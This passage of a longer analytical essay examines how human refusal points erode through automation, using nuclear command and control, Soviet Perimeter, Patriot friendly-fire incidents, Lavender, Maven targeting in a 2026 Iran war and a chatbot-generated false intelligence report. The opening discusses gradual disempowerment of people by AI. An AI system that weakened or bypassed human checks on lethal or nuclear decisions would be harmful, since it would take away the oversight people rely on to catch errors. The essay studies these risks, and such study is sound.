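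Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same incentives act on companies, governments and voters, so governments may fail to restrain companies at the same time as voters fail to restrain governments. Fixing one problem can also create another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people may live well, but the government no longer depends on their work for its revenue. It then has less reason to listen to them, as is already true of states that live on oil money.

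This argument is about what could happen. When the paper was written, the largest change it describes had not appeared in the economic figures. According to the paper, labour's share of US output had stayed near 60% for over a century.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this contain only feedback that makes things worse. Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, but Jedlička thinks people would interpret what was happening, organise and fight back. Serious conflict could start before very powerful AI exists because people expect it, as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a healthy bank.

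Jedlička is probably right to expect resistance, but its success may depend on when it comes. The general strike against the Kapp putsch worked because Germany needed the strikers' labour. If people wait to resist until machines do most of the work, they may have little left to withhold that companies and governments need.

### Telling drift from improvement

After a disaster, investigators look for rules that people had relaxed, and in any large organisation they will probably find some. They have much less reason to look at organisations where people relaxed the same rules and no disaster followed. Rasmussen supported his account with accidents such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge, so it doesn't show how often the same pressures do no harm.

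Alaska's record looks less unusual beside those of other airlines. The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) reported that airlines greased the jackscrew or checked its grease at intervals ranging from 500 flight hours at Airborne Express to 2,500 at Alaska and US Airways. The FAA had approved all of these intervals. US Airways had no such crash, so a long interval alone wasn't enough to cause one. But this kind of failure is so rare that the absence of a crash at US Airways is weak evidence that its interval was safe.

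Another objection is that drift is just a slippery-slope argument, which condemns a harmless first step because of a terrible last one. Such arguments are weak when they give no reason why one step should lead to another. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has described such reasons, including people's tolerance of small changes. Bottlenecks and lost skills are also reasons, but they don't make later removals inevitable. Even if every removal has an 80% chance of leading to another, the first of six leads to all the others only about a third of the time. That risk is too small to justify forbidding an office from scanning its deliveries, but large enough to justify planning how to stop before the last removal.

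An auditor should be able to distinguish drift from improvement before anyone is hurt. She could read the documents that justified each removal, list the other checks they relied on, and find out whether those checks still work. She could also ask whether the organisation has ever rejected or reversed a removal, as it sometimes should if managers are weighing the rising risk.

The most direct test would be to send known bad cases through the entire process and compare the number that get through with the number that got through before the first change. If the new software is better at catching mistakes, the number should fall. A wrongful order is much harder to stage realistically, so a process could pass this test even if nobody in it would refuse such an order from the minister.

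The NTSB's findings are better evidence against Alaska's extensions than the crash itself. The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002) reported the board's finding that the FAA had repeatedly allowed longer intervals without good reason. The board also recommended basing the interval between wear measurements on data about how fast the nut wears. Anyone at the airline or the FAA could have asked for that data in 1996, before the crash.

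## Nuclear command and control

An auditor can't wait for an accident to find out whether a nuclear launch process has become unsafe, and would instead have to list the people in it and work out what each of them could stop. In the United States the list is long, but hardly anyone on it could stop a launch that the president has ordered. Most of the safeguards exist to prevent a launch without the president's order.

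### From sensor to launch

The US military calls its equipment for controlling nuclear weapons NC3, short for nuclear command, control and communications. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that NC3 includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

If Russia fired missiles at the US, infrared satellites would detect the heat of their engines, and radars would detect the missiles later in flight. The warning system uses both because they depend on different physical principles, so a fault that causes a false reading from the satellites should not affect the radars. The military calls this method dual phenomenology. Duty officers then judge whether the attack is real.

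If they think it may be, the president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other commanders. According to a second primer from the Congressional Research Service, they describe the attack and explain the options. The president can choose a prepared war plan from the "football", a case a military aide always carries nearby. If there is time, the president can instead ask Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, for a new plan. The president proves his identity with codes from a card called the "biscuit", and the order goes out to the crews.

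| Step | Who acts | What they can decline to do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellite and radar crews | Report a signal as a real missile |
| Assessment | Duty officers comparing the sensors | Express confidence that an attack is under way |
| Conference | Defence secretary and senior officers | Support the president's choice, though they have no vote |
| Decision | President | Launch, for any reason |
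| Authentication | Pentagon and STRATCOM officers | Pass on an order with the wrong codes, or one they know is unlawful |
| Launch | Crews of two officers | Turn their keys, though other crews can launch instead |

A missile from Russian territory would take about 30 minutes to reach the US, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide if he wanted to launch before the incoming missiles landed. A US land-based missile could then leave its silo two minutes after the order, according to an AFP report on SpaceWar. So even the president, who has complete authority to refuse, is poorly placed to do so during an attack, because he has very little time and can't check the warning himself.

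A president who wants to strike first does not need a warning of an attack, so the process skips the first two steps and the people best placed to catch a mistake.

### Who may refuse the president

The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces the president's "sole authority" over nuclear weapons to a 1948 National Security Council policy, which the Pentagon reaffirmed in 2024. The president needs nobody's agreement to order a launch, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command.

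Officers must obey lawful orders and refuse ones they know to be unlawful. An attack could be unlawful if, for instance, it would kill civilians out of all proportion to its military purpose. But the Congressional Research Service thinks legal doubts are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. Such consultation is still a useful check, since a general who asks hard questions may persuade a president to choose a smaller attack or wait.

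It is hard for an officer to know that an order is unlawful. The Cipher Brief describes a hypothetical order to attack a hostile dictatorship that has a few nuclear weapons and is testing a long-range missile, but has not attacked anyone and shows no sign of preparing to. Lawyers could argue for weeks about whether that order was legal, but an officer might have only minutes to decide. Derek Johnson of Global Zero, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, told AFP that officers would presume a verified order to be legal and would be under massive pressure to obey.

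Missile crews know even less than the generals. They receive a coded launch order with no explanation. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training for this job, asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him. The Air Force had a reason to do this, because a deterrent is less convincing if its crews want an explanation before they launch. But if crew members can't ask Hering's question, even the brave ones lack the information they need to refuse a wrongful order.

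Officials have sometimes tried to add a check informally. In Nixon's last weeks in office, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to consult him about any unusual order from the White House. His authority to do this was doubtful, and nobody knows whether the commanders would have waited for him. Some members of Congress want a formal check on a US nuclear first strike. Both sides in that debate accept that a president under nuclear attack would have no time to ask Congress.

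### Keys, codes and votes

Launch crews work in pairs so that no single person can fire a missile. According to the National Park Service, the switches at Delta One, a Minuteman launch centre in South Dakota, were 12 feet apart, so one officer could not reach both. Air Force Global Strike Command describes a version in which the crew must turn a key and three switches at the same moment, which takes four hands. This casts only one vote, and a launch needs votes from two crews. The Air Force says this helps prevent a launch centre from "going rogue".

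Launching the missiles also requires a code, which crews should receive only with a genuine order. Blair (2015), a former launch officer and later Princeton researcher, maintained that before 1977 the code was eight zeroes and that every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that no such code had ever unlocked or launched a Minuteman. If Blair was right, the code gave no protection against unauthorised launch by crews for years.

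Two-person crews and voting between launch centres protect well against rogue officers but poorly against a wrongful order. Each squadron of fifty Minuteman missiles has five launch centres, each with two officers on duty, and any two centres can launch all fifty missiles. Rogue officers would have to take over two centres and get the code. To stop an order from the president, at least four of the five crews would have to refuse.

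Suppose each officer refuses with probability 0.3, whatever the others do, and one refusal is enough to withhold a crew's vote. A crew then refuses with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. The chance that at least four of the five crews refuse is

0.51⁵ + 5 × 0.51⁴ × 0.49 ≈ 0.20.

Suppose five two-person crews receive a launch order, and each officer has an independent 30% chance of refusing. If both officers in a crew must comply, but any two crews are enough to launch, the launch goes ahead 80% of the time. If the order instead had to pass through the same ten people in sequence, and any of them could stop it, it would go through only 2.8% of the time. Real launch officers probably refuse far less often than 30%, because the Air Force selects and drills them to respond at once. Submarines and bombers could also carry out the order.

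The Air Force has a good reason for this arrangement. If every centre had to agree to a launch, an enemy could disable fifty missiles by destroying one centre. But this redundancy also makes it harder for crews to block a president's order by refusing to carry it out.

### Faster consoles and fewer launch centres

Engineers have changed the crews' work several times but kept the two-person rule. In the early Minuteman years, a team had to travel to a silo to change a missile's target. During the 1970s, the Air Force installed equipment that let crews load new targets from the launch centre. In the 1990s, it introduced the Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT) console, which combined both officers' controls and automated much of how they handled messages and targets.

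Faster retargeting has advantages. A president who can choose among many limited attacks is less likely to have to choose between a massive strike and nothing. Remote retargeting also made it easy to carry out the 1994 agreement between the US and Russia to stop aiming their missiles at each other, though it made reversing that change equally easy. The old method was slow, but the team that drove out to the silo knew that somebody was changing the plan. Nobody had to justify eliminating the trip, because it hadn't been designed as a safeguard.

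The next change will come with Sentinel, the missile that will replace Minuteman. Salem (2025), in *Is there a need for new ICBM siloes for Sentinel?*, reported that fibre-optic cables might let the Air Force halve the number of launch centres from the present 45. Officials now plan 24, with three wing command centres and roughly 5,000 miles of cable, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM Restructure to Bring ‘More Capability Faster,’ Top Commanders Say*. Two-officer crews will still be on duty around the clock, according to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *LGM-35A Sentinel*. With one crew in each centre, the number of officers on duty at any time would fall from 90 to 48.

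This looks like the removal of 42 people who might refuse. But since any two crews can outvote the rest, the total matters less than how many centres can command the same missiles. If the two-vote rule stays and each officer again refuses with probability 0.3, the results are:

| Centres that can command the same missiles | Officers on duty there | Launch orders that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 48.5% |
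| 5 (as now) | 10 | 80.0% |
| 8 | 16 | 96.0% |

Collective refusal becomes easier if planners keep small groups of missiles and give each group three launch centres, even though fewer people are on duty. It becomes much harder if they use the new cables to let all eight centres in a wing command all its missiles. The voting rule for Sentinel matters more for assessing the change than the number of launch centres, but the Air Force's fact sheet does not give it. Under either arrangement, the crews would still not know why they had received the order.

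### Three false alarms

The people who have prevented disasters were mostly at the other end of the chain, where officers judge whether a warning is real.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning system. Missile crews went on higher alert, fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. Meanwhile, officers were able to check the warning without relying on the computer, by contacting the people who ran the satellites and radars. None of those people had seen any missiles, and within about six minutes the officers concluded that there was no attack.

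The following June, a faulty chip in a communications device put false numbers on screens at Strategic Air Command, which at the time ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The screens showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers followed no sensible pattern, screens at other command centres did not match, and the sensors had again detected no missiles. The same chip caused another false alarm three days later.

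In one of these episodes, according to a memoir by the former CIA director Robert Gates, a military aide called the president's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, in the middle of the night. The aide reported hundreds of missiles and then, in a second call, thousands. Brzezinski was about to phone President Carter when the aide called again to say it was a false alarm. Accounts differ on the numbers and on whether this happened in 1979 or 1980.

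In the most famous case, on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for a new satellite warning system when it reported one American missile and then four more. The satellites had probably registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines. Klare (2020), in *‘Skynet’ Revisited*, recounts that Petrov waited, then told his superiors he thought it was a computer error. Petrov later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that the ground radars had detected nothing. He also said that he had not been certain.

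Petrov's job was to judge the warning and report it to people who would advise the Soviet leadership, and he refused to endorse it. Popular accounts sometimes describe him as the man who refused to press the button, but he had no button or launch key and never received an order to launch.

How close this came to war remains disputed. Klare credits Petrov with averting a possible nuclear exchange. Russian officials have since argued that a launch would have required confirmation from other sources, which the radars would not have supplied. That is plausible, but the leaders above Petrov would have had only minutes to decide, and US-Soviet relations were very tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month. Petrov probably removed a real danger, though nobody can say how large it was.

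An engineer could program a system to distrust a warning of only five missiles, or one that the radars did not confirm, so Klare goes too far in writing that machines are incapable of such doubts. But someone would have to think of the rule beforehand. Petrov had expectations about how a war would start and knew that the new satellites were largely unproven. He could apply that knowledge to a fault that nobody had planned for, though another officer on the same shift might have passed the warning on.

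### AI in the warning system

Machine learning could prevent some of these alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to discard false missile tracks by checking an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of earlier launches, or recognise a failing sensor. The last kind might have caught the faulty chip in 1980 before bomber crews started their engines. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit also plans to combine data from satellites, radars and other sources to find connections that analysts miss.

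Combining sensor data could weaken one of the old safeguards. In 1979, officers could compare the computer's picture with what the individual sensor crews had seen. If a model merges satellite and radar data before anyone looks at them, an officer may see one confident assessment instead of two independent ones. An error in the model would then affect what she sees from both sources. Designers can avoid this by keeping the separate readings available, but the officer also needs time to check them and the habit of doing so.

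Engineers have to train attack-detection models on simulations because there has never been a nuclear missile attack. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) warns that a model might learn patterns that exist only in the simulations, and then mistake a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear war. An enemy might also tamper with the training data. If a model had worked well in every exercise, officers would already trust it when the first real crisis came.

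Experts disagree about how much of this has already happened. In *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) consider it highly likely that AI is entering US nuclear command and control. They cite STRATCOM's 2025 statement to Congress, which called AI "central" to modernising the system, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with government nuclear laboratories. The laboratory work is weak evidence because it concerns research and the models' risks, not the command of weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems.

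The latest assessment is closer to Shanahan's. In 2024, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp had argued that AI brought both risks and opportunities to nuclear command. When they returned to the subject in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they found that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. It was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and had used AI to support operations against Iran. Some nuclear work continued, such as defending the command systems against hackers.

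Shanahan doesn't find this very reassuring, because intelligence from ordinary military systems also shapes nuclear decisions. Suppose a language model summarises reports of Russian troop movements, an analyst copies part of the summary into a briefing, and the briefing reaches the president's conference. The model has then influenced what the president believes about Russia's intentions without being part of the nuclear command system. Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This would help, but a president with eight minutes left could not tell from a label alone which sentence to doubt.

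### What the promises cover

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had publicly made such a commitment with the US. The statement is not binding and includes no way to check compliance, but Scharre and Depp call it a valuable first step.

The American policy behind it was broader. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the government promised to keep a human in the loop for every step "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President". The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch to the warnings and advice that reach the president. But the government did not explain what a person has to do to be in the loop for a sensor reading, and a later administration can replace the policy.

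Congress passed a narrower measure in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act, which makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". These safeguards include checks on whether an order is genuine and the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The section doesn't require a person to check the information behind those decisions, and it contains no penalty. Another passage supports using AI to strengthen the security of early-warning networks.

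The following year's act seems to have added little on this point. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists selected new rules on cybersecurity, model testing and Chinese AI, but none on nuclear launch.

Congress was considering a firmer rule in 2026. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a flat ban on using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee left out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed that month in *S. 4656* (2026). *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) reports that Democrats were still trying to change other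 parts of the defence bill in mid-November, so the approved ban was not yet law.

According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026), a memorandum of 5 June from President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to adopt AI faster and to make its AI systems controllable. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons.

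Both the Biden–Xi statement and the Senate's ban protect human control of the final decision but leave the earlier steps largely open to automation. A president could keep sole control of the launch while software assessed the attack, ranked the targets and drew up the list of responses. Such upstream automation can turn a president into a nominal checkpoint without violating either measure.

The Arms Control Association has proposed keeping the warning system separate from the system that authorises a launch, with a person carrying information from one to the other. It also wants the Pentagon to identify what people do in the old command systems and preserve those tasks in the new ones. The second proposal is probably more useful for preventing the gradual, accidental loss of human checks, because engineers are replacing many of about 250 systems and can easily remove a check they didn't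 know was there. Congress has ordered one independent "fail-safe" review of nuclear safety.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union is the country known to have come closest to automating the launch itself. Its leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could order a response, so in the 1980s their forces introduced a system called Perimeter, or the Dead Hand.

Former Soviet officers have described how the Soviet Perimeter system worked. Commanders had to activate it during a crisis. It then used light, radiation and seismic sensors to check for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and tested whether it could still reach the military leadership. If it detected explosions and could not reach the leadership, the authority to launch passed to a small duty crew in a deep bunker. The crew could then launch rockets that would fly across the country, broadcasting launch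 orders to the surviving missiles.

Perimeter therefore automated the transfer of authority but left people to act on it. The crew could have refused, with nobody above them to punish a refusal. But they would have had little information, cut off underground with a machine indicating that their country was under nuclear attack.

Viktor Surikov, a Soviet designer, told the American researcher John Hines in the 1990s that his institute had designed a fully automatic version of Perimeter, and that the chief of the General Staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, had rejected it. Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on Perimeter, also said that the final system kept a human crew.

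These accounts agree on the main point but rely on the recollections of a few retired insiders, and interviewees disagreed about some details. No published Soviet document settles the matter. The evidence that Perimeter existed is stronger, because the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still on duty. Klare also mentions Russian media reports that it now uses some form of AI, but these reports deserve much less confidence.

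Perimeter may have made a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who fears losing the ability to retaliate has a reason to launch as soon as a warning arrives, before anyone knows whether it is false. With Perimeter active, he could wait, knowing that someone would retaliate if the warning was true and he died. This is a serious argument for automating part of the process, but it depends on reliable sensors and on the crew staying in the bunker.

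### Threats that nobody can call off

Some American writers want a similar system. Klare cites Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argued that faster missiles may leave US leaders too little time to respond, so the country might need an AI system to detect an attack and direct the retaliation, using responses decided in advance. Shanahan rejected the idea ("No. We do not") while he was still running the Pentagon's AI centre.

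*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) examines a more aggressive use, in which a country automates its weapons to make its threats believable. Suppose Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack if NATO helps Estonia. NATO might doubt the threat, because carrying it out could bring nuclear retaliation on Russia. If a computer will fire automatically when NATO intervenes, Russia's leaders can no longer back down, so NATO has more reason to believe them.

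In an experiment, more than 100 members of the UK Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030 and a threat to use at least one nuclear weapon. Some, chosen at random, read that an automatic system would carry out the threat, and the rest read that people would control the weapons as usual. Members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat when it was automated. Members of Parliament were nine percentage points more likely to support backing down when the threat was automated, although on average they did not find it more believable.

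The result for the public is fairly solid, but the result for politicians is much weaker because chance could easily produce a nine-point gap between two groups of about fifty. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain about a machine they couldn't bargain with, which would explain why they gave way without finding the threat more credible. Survey respondents also couldn't ask whether the system was real. A government would ask, and it would be hard to convince because Russia would not let it inspect the computer code. Soviet leaders kept Perimeter secret, so it did not help them make threats in this way.

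Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such a system. They want NATO countries to avoid automating launches, to strengthen their ability to retaliate and to seek a binding international ban, though they admit that a ban may be impossible to verify. But by their argument, a government might deliberately remove its last refusal points because the people there might have second thoughts. In offices and software companies, most of the removals happened because people were slow or made mistakes.

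Automatic launch also makes a false alarm more dangerous. In the survey's scenario, Russia's weapons would fire when its sensors detected NATO forces coming to Estonia's aid. If the sensors mistook an exercise for an intervention, or someone loaded the wrong test data, no duty officer would be able to call the alarm an error.

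## Air defence and military targeting

By most accounts, even the Soviet Perimeter system left the final launch to a human crew. In air defence, however, crews on warships and at missile batteries have been able since about 1980 to switch on a mode in which the machine tracks an object, classifies it as hostile and fires. The crew stays at the console to stop the machine if necessary.

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, trace how crews came to have this job. They catalogued 28 air defence systems: eleven for close defence of ships and bases, eleven that cover a wider area, and six designed to hit ballistic missiles. They also studied four systems that had mistakenly shot down two allied military jets and three airliners, killing all 764 people on the airliners.

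### From gunner to supervisor

In the Second World War, a US Navy gunner tracked an aircraft by hand and fired when he chose, while his gunsight calculated how far ahead to aim. Faster aircraft and then missiles left crews less time to react. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with missiles that flew low over the sea, and navies began to build guns that could react without a gunner. Later software updates gradually automated more of the work. In automatic mode, five of the short-range systems in the catalogue reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to firing at it.

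Bode and Watts describe this as a move from active control to passive supervision. The operator has very little left to do, but it is extremely hard, because she has to notice within seconds that the machine is wrong, mostly from information the machine has already processed. Some systems require her approval before they fire, while others give her a limited time to veto. Bode and Watts argue that when she has six seconds to decide, requiring her approval becomes much like giving her a veto.

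They also claim that by operating such weapons for decades, armed forces set an unspoken norm for how small a human role was acceptable, well before diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in 2014. The best evidence comes from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants rules for every weapon that selects targets by sensor yet treated the Phalanx naval gun and Israel's Iron Dome as unproblematic. It reasoned that they work within tight limits, fire at munitions and let a human override them.

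An unspoken norm is hard to prove, and the campaigners may have judged these weapons to be fairly safe. Bode and Watts relied on public sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and five failures can't show how often crews succeed. But Bode and Watts have a good reply to the point about overriding, since a person has little chance to override a system in six seconds.

In their view, to have meaningful control over an attack, an operator needs to understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation around her, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choice instead of trusting it. She should also be able to abort the attack. These requirements cover skill, information and physical means, and they imply enough time, but like the lists DiNapoli compared, they leave out the authority to refuse.

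### The Patriot in 2003

The Patriot is an American missile system that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. Its software classifies each object the radar detects, partly by how the object flies, and shows it to two operators as a symbol. In semi-automatic mode, the operators decide whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system can fire without further human action once they have set the launchers to "ready", and they have a few seconds to stop it.

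The US Army trusted the Patriot's automatic mode partly because of the system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. Officials credited Patriots with destroying 79% of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel. Congressional investigators later put the success rate below 9%. By 2003 the Army had nevertheless cut operators' training and was using less experienced crews.

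The first loss of the 2003 Iraq war happened like this:

1. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*.
2. Its identification equipment, which answers a coded radio query to show that an aircraft is friendly, wasn't working. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that investigators suspected a power failure, and that the equipment seemed normal to the two men on board.
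3. The Patriot software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, instead of the ones Iraq was known to have.
4. The Patriot crew queried the object and got no reply. Believing that it was coming for them, they launched a missile, which killed both airmen.

Their battery was in "autonomous" mode. In this case the word means that it was working separately from the wider air defence network, and the crew still had to launch the missile themselves. They were therefore formally in the loop, but they met the conditions for a refusal point very unevenly:

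| Condition | What the Patriot crew had |
|---|---|
| Information | A wrong classification, no reply from the jet and a limited picture of other air traffic |
| Time | About one minute |
| Skill | Training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system |
| Authority | Rules that allowed them to fire in self-defence |
| Physical means | Full control, because the missile left only when they launched it |

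The operators could have held fire, or switched off the radar that a real anti-radiation missile would have followed. Either choice could have killed them if the software was right, and they had little reason to doubt it. The Army already knew the classification was unreliable, but it treated this as a software problem with a fix on the way and didn't properly warn the operators.

US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British minister cited the failed identification equipment, the wide classification criteria and rules of engagement that were "not sufficiently robust" (Hansard, 2004). Both findings are consistent with the crew having acted as the Army had trained it to.

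Two days later, by Bode and Watts's account, a Patriot locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired back and hit the battery. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot. Patriot radars had been showing ballistic missiles that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre, who has studied the case, an officer reacted to one of these false tracks by ordering launchers to the ready. This was only an order to prepare, but one battery was in automatic mode, so it fired.

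The two coalition aircraft that Patriots shot down accounted for 18% of the system's 11 engagements in the war, a rate the Army called unacceptable. But they were only about one in 20,000 of the coalition's roughly 41,000 flights. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, mistakes can make up a large share of the shots even if the error rate is very low. Because the mistakes are so rare, an operator may train for months without seeing the kind she is there to catch.

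Afterwards the US restored a refusal point by requiring specific permission from the air force before a Patriot fired. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the system for years, wrote that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile arrives before the air force can give permission. The problem arose because the same system had to deal with both missiles, which leave no time to ask, and aircraft, which may be friendly.

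### Lavender

Armies usually choose ground targets hours or days before they attack, so the speed of an incoming missile can't explain a hurried review of those targets.

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people. A person had to approve each target, but The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) says that reviewers reportedly spent as little as 20 seconds on a target. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) notes that the original report described the reviewers as a "rubber stamp", even though the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

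One person spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If one name in ten was wrong, the list included 3,700 people who should not have been on it. The officers said the main check was whether the target was a man. That would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had his old phone.

The officers also said that the army had approved wide use of Lavender after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90% correct. Sampling is a reasonable way to measure an error rate, but it could not show which names outside the sample were wrong, and the reviewers had too little time to find out.

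The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently under international law. The Soufan Center (2026) notes that an operator's review was formally required, while reporting from Gaza described minimal checks. Both sides agree that a person approved the targets but disagree about what that person did. The officers' accounts are fairly credible because they are detailed and come from several people, but outsiders haven't been able to inspect the system or its records. The military could settle much of the dispute by publishing how long its analysts spent on each name.

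### Maven and the school in Minab

The US military uses the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. Maven's core functions, according to Defense One (2026), are generating targets, matching weapons to them and assessing the damage afterwards.

It also needs far fewer people. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that an Army targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven could match the work of a staff of about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison is rough because the 20 worked in exercises rather than a war. If each person had a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing something badly wrong with an operation and objecting, the chance of at least one objection would be 86% with 2,000 people and 2% with 20.

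The US and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Military Times, or one every 86 seconds on average. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said Maven had identified priority targets and helped choose the weapons. Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI helped his forces make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" (GZERO Media, *How AI is being used in the Iran war*, 2026) and that humans always made the final decision on targets (The Truth International, *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war*).

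One of the first day's targets was an elementary school in the southeastern city of Minab. Counts of the dead range from more than 150 to more than 170, most of them children. The US had listed the building as an Iranian naval facility, and sources told CNN that the coordinates came from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. According to The Decoder, an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool not connected to the official target database, so the warning never reached the people choosing targets.

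How far AI is to blame remains disputed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former military officials and others familiar with the campaign, who blamed the people who had compiled the target lists. They thought AI would probably not have missed the subtle changes in satellite images that those people missed. Their account is plausible, and if it is right, the software didn't invent the target. The pace of the campaign could still have contributed, because a staff that had to approve only a few dozen targets that day would have had more chance to look at a recent photograph of each, though it might not have done so.

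It is unclear whether anyone looked at the school again before the strike. Military Times reported that people asking whether a human had verified the target were still waiting for an official explanation. A reviewer who saw only the database entry would have seen what appeared to be a valid military target and had no reason to refuse. Another approver relying on the same entry would have made the same mistake.

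Palantir has since changed Maven so that it re-examines the underlying intelligence before recommending a target, according to a Bloomberg report that Keating cites. This may catch stale data better than another human sign-off would, because software can check the age of every entry on a list of 1,000. But Maven can find the 2019 warning only if somebody connects it to the tool where the analyst wrote the warning.

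### The Chinese ship

In the same war, a false intelligence report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The report, which had circulated across the military that spring, said the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's cargo list. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says that forces prepared to intercept the vessel, and Keating adds that aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered that the report was entirely false.

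The account rests on four anonymous sources, one of whom thought the incident "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, since boarding a ship doesn't have to lead to fighting. People made every decision in the story. The analyst chose to trust the chatbot, officers chose to pass on the report, and commanders chose to send aircraft. They could all have refused, and they lacked only the knowledge that the cargo was harmless. General Shanahan's worry that a language model could shape nuclear decisions from outside the command system applies here almost unchanged.

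Somebody did stop the operation, so at least one check worked. Whatever person or procedure caught the error would be a useful model, but unfortunately the public reports don't explain how it happened.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, told Keating that bad analysts failed to question their sources long before AI. With AI, she said, it is easier to be confident and harder to see where the information came from. An officer can ask a hesitant analyst how she knows something, but an analyst who got it from a chatbot may be unable to answer.

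### Drones that nobody can call back

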